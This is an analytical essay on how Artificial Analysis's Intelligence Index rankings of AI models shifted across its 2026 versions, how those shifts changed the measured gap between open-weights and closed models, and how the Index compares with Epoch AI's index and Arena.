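Listing the "Federal Reserve" as a user overstates its use of the Index, which was a sentence or two in a speech by one governor, Cook. Her speeches aren't official policy, and she doesn't seem to have relied on the Index since. *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (Cook, 2026) cited no ranking of models. To show how capable AI had become, she pointed to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find previously undetectable flaws in widely used software.

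Fed economists also chose other sources when they assembled public data for tracking AI's effects on the economy. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warned that high benchmark scores don't necessarily mean a model can do a job. They measured capability with data from METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For costs, they used South Korean export prices for memory chips and chip price data from the research group Epoch AI.

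Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a series of token prices, although Artificial Analysis collects them. One reason was that a better model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens per task. Artificial Analysis's cost-per-task measure largely solves that problem. Their other objection, that large customers may negotiate private discounts and pay less than the posted prices, is harder to answer. They didn't discuss Artificial Analysis, so their choice of data doesn't show what they think of its rankings.

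*The Price of Progress* (2025), an academic study of how quickly AI is getting cheaper, uses old Artificial Analysis prices recovered from the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of websites. It matches the prices with test scores from Epoch AI and estimates how fast the price of a given level of performance falls, assuming a steady percentage decline over time. Because the scores come from Epoch AI, the estimates don't depend on which tests Artificial Analysis puts in its Index or how it weights them.

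## How far the rankings shape views of the frontier

When Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its Intelligence Index, it rescores models that haven't changed, so any difference in their scores must come from the tests or the grading. Each new version is therefore a natural experiment in how much the picture of the frontier depends on one company's choices.

In 2026 the same few companies stayed near the top through most of the changes, but the measured gap between the leaders and the best open-weights models changed much more.

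| Version change | Model | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3 to v4.0, January | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64 | 40 |
| v4.0 to v4.1, June | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 55 | 44 |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |
| v4.3 to v5, October | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 44 | 32 |

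The move to version 4 of the index in January lowered scores sharply but barely changed the gaps between models. On the previous version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded a tie at 73 between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Version 4 put GPT-5.2 two points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 between them. MiniMax-M2.1 scored 64 on the old version, according to Aigazine's *MiniMax M2.1 climbs into top 5 open-weights AI models*, and Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) implies a score of 40 on the new one. Its distance from GPT-5.2 therefore grew from nine points to ten.

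The press reported this change well. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* explained that top scores had dropped because the tests were harder, and The Decoder called the result a three-way tie. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* noted that the new tests still didn't separate the leaders. It also disclosed Andrew Ng's investment in Artificial Analysis, which DeepLearning.AI's earlier article on MiniMax-M2 had not done.

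The June update had a larger effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 six points behind GPT-5.5. The gap doubled to 12 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell as far as Kimi did, so Kimi stayed three points behind it. Whether the new tests set open models back therefore depended on which US company they were compared with.

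By mid-June Kimi K2.6 was 12 points behind GPT-5.5, which undercuts some of the earlier coverage. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* had treated a three-point gap as the sign of "a major shift". Three of the nine extra points came from OpenAI releasing a better model, and the other six from the new tests.

In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six labs had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 entered at 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5. After two updates to the index in September, Artificial Analysis listed models above 50 from only Anthropic and OpenAI. Fable 5 now scored 50 and Kimi K3 44, so the gap between them had doubled to six points. The July report was accurate, but its threshold of 50 was meaningful only for the version of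 the index then in use.

### The open-weights gap in version 5

Artificial Analysis announced in October that version 5 had widened the open-weights gap "from 3 points to 12". The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet released. Among models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led with 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gave both figures in the same bullet point.

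The 12-point gap measures how close a lab that publishes its weights had come to the frontier, while the 26-point gap measures how much a company gave up that day if it had to run a model on its own machines.

The starting figure of three points almost certainly counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as well. When version 4.3 launched in September, the best released models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 44, according to a copy of Artificial Analysis's post in the newsletter The Code. That was nine points behind the leaders. The gap therefore grew from three points to 12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro included, and from about nine to 26 without it, so comparing three with 26 mixes the two measures.

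The nine-point and 26-point gaps are also measured against different leaders, because Opus 5.5 wasn't in the September results. GPT-6 Astra was in both sets of results. It gained four points in version 5 while GLM-5.3 lost 12, so the gap between them grew from nine points to 25.

Part of that growth, from nine points to 25, is a change of scale. Version 5 also widened the range of scores that a single model gets at different effort settings, from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the nine-point gap had stretched by similar factors, between 1.45 and 2, it would have become 13 to 18 points. As a rough estimate, then, between a quarter and a half of the 25-point gap came from GLM-5.3 doing worse on something the new tests measured.

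The larger of the two version 5 gaps soon narrowed. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released the weights by November 5. The release cut the gap between Opus 5.5 and the best downloadable model from 26 points to 12, though no scores had changed. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few organizations have the hardware to run it themselves.

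In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, published on the Chinese news site DoNews, Yang (杨, 2026) carefully reported both the 12 and the 26 and noted that Moonshot planned to release the weights by November 4. But Yang also wrote that the private tests had removed the score inflation caused by labs optimizing for public questions, a claim that Artificial Analysis had not made about any particular model.

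The individual results only partly support Yang. Four tests account for about 11.5 of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Effect on the gap | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points | No |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points | Yes |

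More than half of the gap came from two public tests. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the Index, so labs may have had little chance to prepare for it, but HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of an exam that has long been public. If Kimi's scores had depended on practice with public questions, it should have done better on HLE-Diamond. But Kimi's only first place was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public.

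An earlier result also counts against Yang's explanation. In July, Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Saturation and gaming

Artificial Analysis gives two main reasons for changing its tests. One is saturation, when the best models get nearly everything right. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that the company dropped in January, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.7%. For the same reason, it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond, a science exam, in September. By then even an open-weights model, MiniMax-M3, had reached 93% on GPQA, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026).

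Saturated tests make models look closer than they are, because a test that every model passes adds nothing to the gap between their scores. This may explain some of the apparent convergence between open and closed models.

The other reason is gaming, such as training a model on a test's questions or close imitations of them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the Index in September, it said it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". The share of the Index that uses private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.

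Artificial Analysis does not accuse any lab of cheating in the announcements, and some evidence suggests that score inflation was small on at least one test. For version 5, the company revised AA-Omniscience by removing questions that were public or too easy, adding new ones and fixing errors. Models' scores fell by two points on average, with a median drop of 0.6. The drop should have been larger if models had memorized many of the public questions, though most of the test was already private.

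Private tests don't always favor US labs either. On September 2, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59, two points more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored in July. Two days later, version 4.2 of the index doubled the weight on private tests, and Moonshot ranked above Google.

In the version 4.2 announcement, Artificial Analysis also said it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" through recent major launches. This is defensible, because if the tests had changed during July's rush of releases, nobody could have compared Kimi K3 with the models released a week earlier. But it also means that Artificial Analysis knew its tests were aging while labs and reporters quoted the results, including Kimi K3's widely reported three-point gap.

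### The case for and against a single score

A big advantage of a single score is that a lab can't pick the test on which its model did best. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests in version 5, so labs could truthfully have claimed a first place in the launch document for each. An average with published weights covers the same tests for every model and limits what a lab can gain by gaming any one of them.

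Artificial Analysis acknowledges in its methodology that the Index has limitations and may not suit every use. The company also says it is "confident that [the Index] is a more useful synthesis comparison" than any other metric. It offers no test of that claim, such as checking whether the Index predicts how satisfied buyers are with a model.

One objection to the Index is that its weights are a matter of judgment, and the order of close rivals depends on them. The order of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra changed twice within two months. Fable led on version 4.2. The two tied at 53 on version 4.3, after Artificial Analysis replaced two tests that carried 15% of the weight. Astra led by at least two points on version 5.

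Artificial Analysis gives a margin of error of about one point, which it estimated by running some models more than ten times, according to VentureBeat. This measures variation between runs, but a different choice of tests or graders can move scores further. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three tests to a new grading model in August and updated a fourth, most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The top three models in July had been only three points apart.

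*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that stay the same size, as seconds do. If that is right, a 12-point gap isn't four times as large as a three-point gap, even on the same version of the Index. It may be better to measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months ago the leading closed models were as good as today's best open one.

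*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies version 4.1 to every model since 2023 to measure the lag in time. But that version's tests are so hard that early models all score near the bottom, where their order is unreliable. For example, the small Solar Mini ranks above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, which were stronger models at the time.

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. The main Index is poorly suited to such comparisons. Its top score fell from 73 in December 2025 to 58 in October 2026, although models had improved a great deal.

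### Other rankings

Epoch AI had already built an index that stays comparable when the tests change, and Yang reports that the Progress Index draws on Epoch's method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model a capability and each test a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a test depends on the difference between the two. As capability increases, the score rises roughly in a straight line through the middle of the test's range, then flattens as the test becomes too easy. Because many models have scores on several of the same tests, Epoch can work out how hard a new test is and add it without resetting every model's score.

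By this measure, the top score has risen from 122, set by GPT-4 in March 2023, to 174, according to a Globaia chart of Epoch's data. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The record passed from one lab to another 12 times during the climb. Epoch's index shows steady progress over a period when Artificial Analysis's top score fell. Epoch still has to choose which tests to include, and it acknowledges that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of the real world.

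Arena and Artificial Analysis sometimes rank different models first. In January, VentureBeat noted that Gemini 3 was still first on many of Arena's leaderboards, while it was third on the Intelligence Index. In July, Kimi K3 was first on Arena's web development leaderboard, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and third on the Index. Both rankings can be right, because Arena measures which answers people prefer and the Index mostly measures whether a model completes a task correctly.

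Reporters can also cite other rankings. In 2025 the South China Morning Post used LiveBench, another independent set of tests, to report that Alibaba's Qwen3 had overtaken DeepSeek's R1 as the top open model. In *Alibaba's Qwen3 topples DeepSeek's R1 as world's highest-ranked open-source AI model*, Jiang added that Qwen3 still trailed the best closed models and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

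It is hard to credit Artificial Analysis alone with changes in opinion. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that benchmark results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had undermined a consensus among Western analysts that Chinese models were at least six months behind. Those analysts could have seen similar results in several places, including Z.ai's own launch material. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably Kimi K3 did real work.

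### Whether anyone acts on the rankings

A ranking can be cited without being influential. A lab has usually finished a model before it quotes the model's rank, and a stockbroker may cite a ranking to support a recommendation it would have made anyway.

The clearest evidence of the rankings' influence is in what people say about models. Willison praised Qwen 3.8 27B in a post that cited only its Index score and size, and Open Source For You announced a major shift because of a three-point gap. In both cases the score seems to have shaped the judgment.

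There is much less evidence about whether the rankings affect behavior. VentureBeat described them as "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers" but gave no example of a purchase that depended on them. Cerebras told investors about its speed ranking but did not say that the ranking had won it any customers. None of the launches, articles and investor documents discussed above connects a ranking to a sale, a change in usage or a movement in a share price.

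It is also unclear whether labs train for the Index. Artificial Analysis added GDPval-AA, its test of professional work, in January. In February, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 136 rating points higher on that test than M2.1 had, while its overall score rose by only two points and it hallucinated more often. This suggests MiniMax may have been aiming at the new test. But customers pay for professional work, so MiniMax had good reason to improve at it anyway, and a month or so is little time to redirect training.

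New versions of the Index could help settle the question. GLM-5.3 lost 12 points on October 27 without any change to the model. If buyers follow the Index, its usage should have fallen relative to GPT-6 Astra's in the following weeks, and data from companies that host many models could show whether it did. The comparison would be imperfect because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Index a day later and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights the week after. Both could have drawn users away from GLM-5.3 whatever its score.
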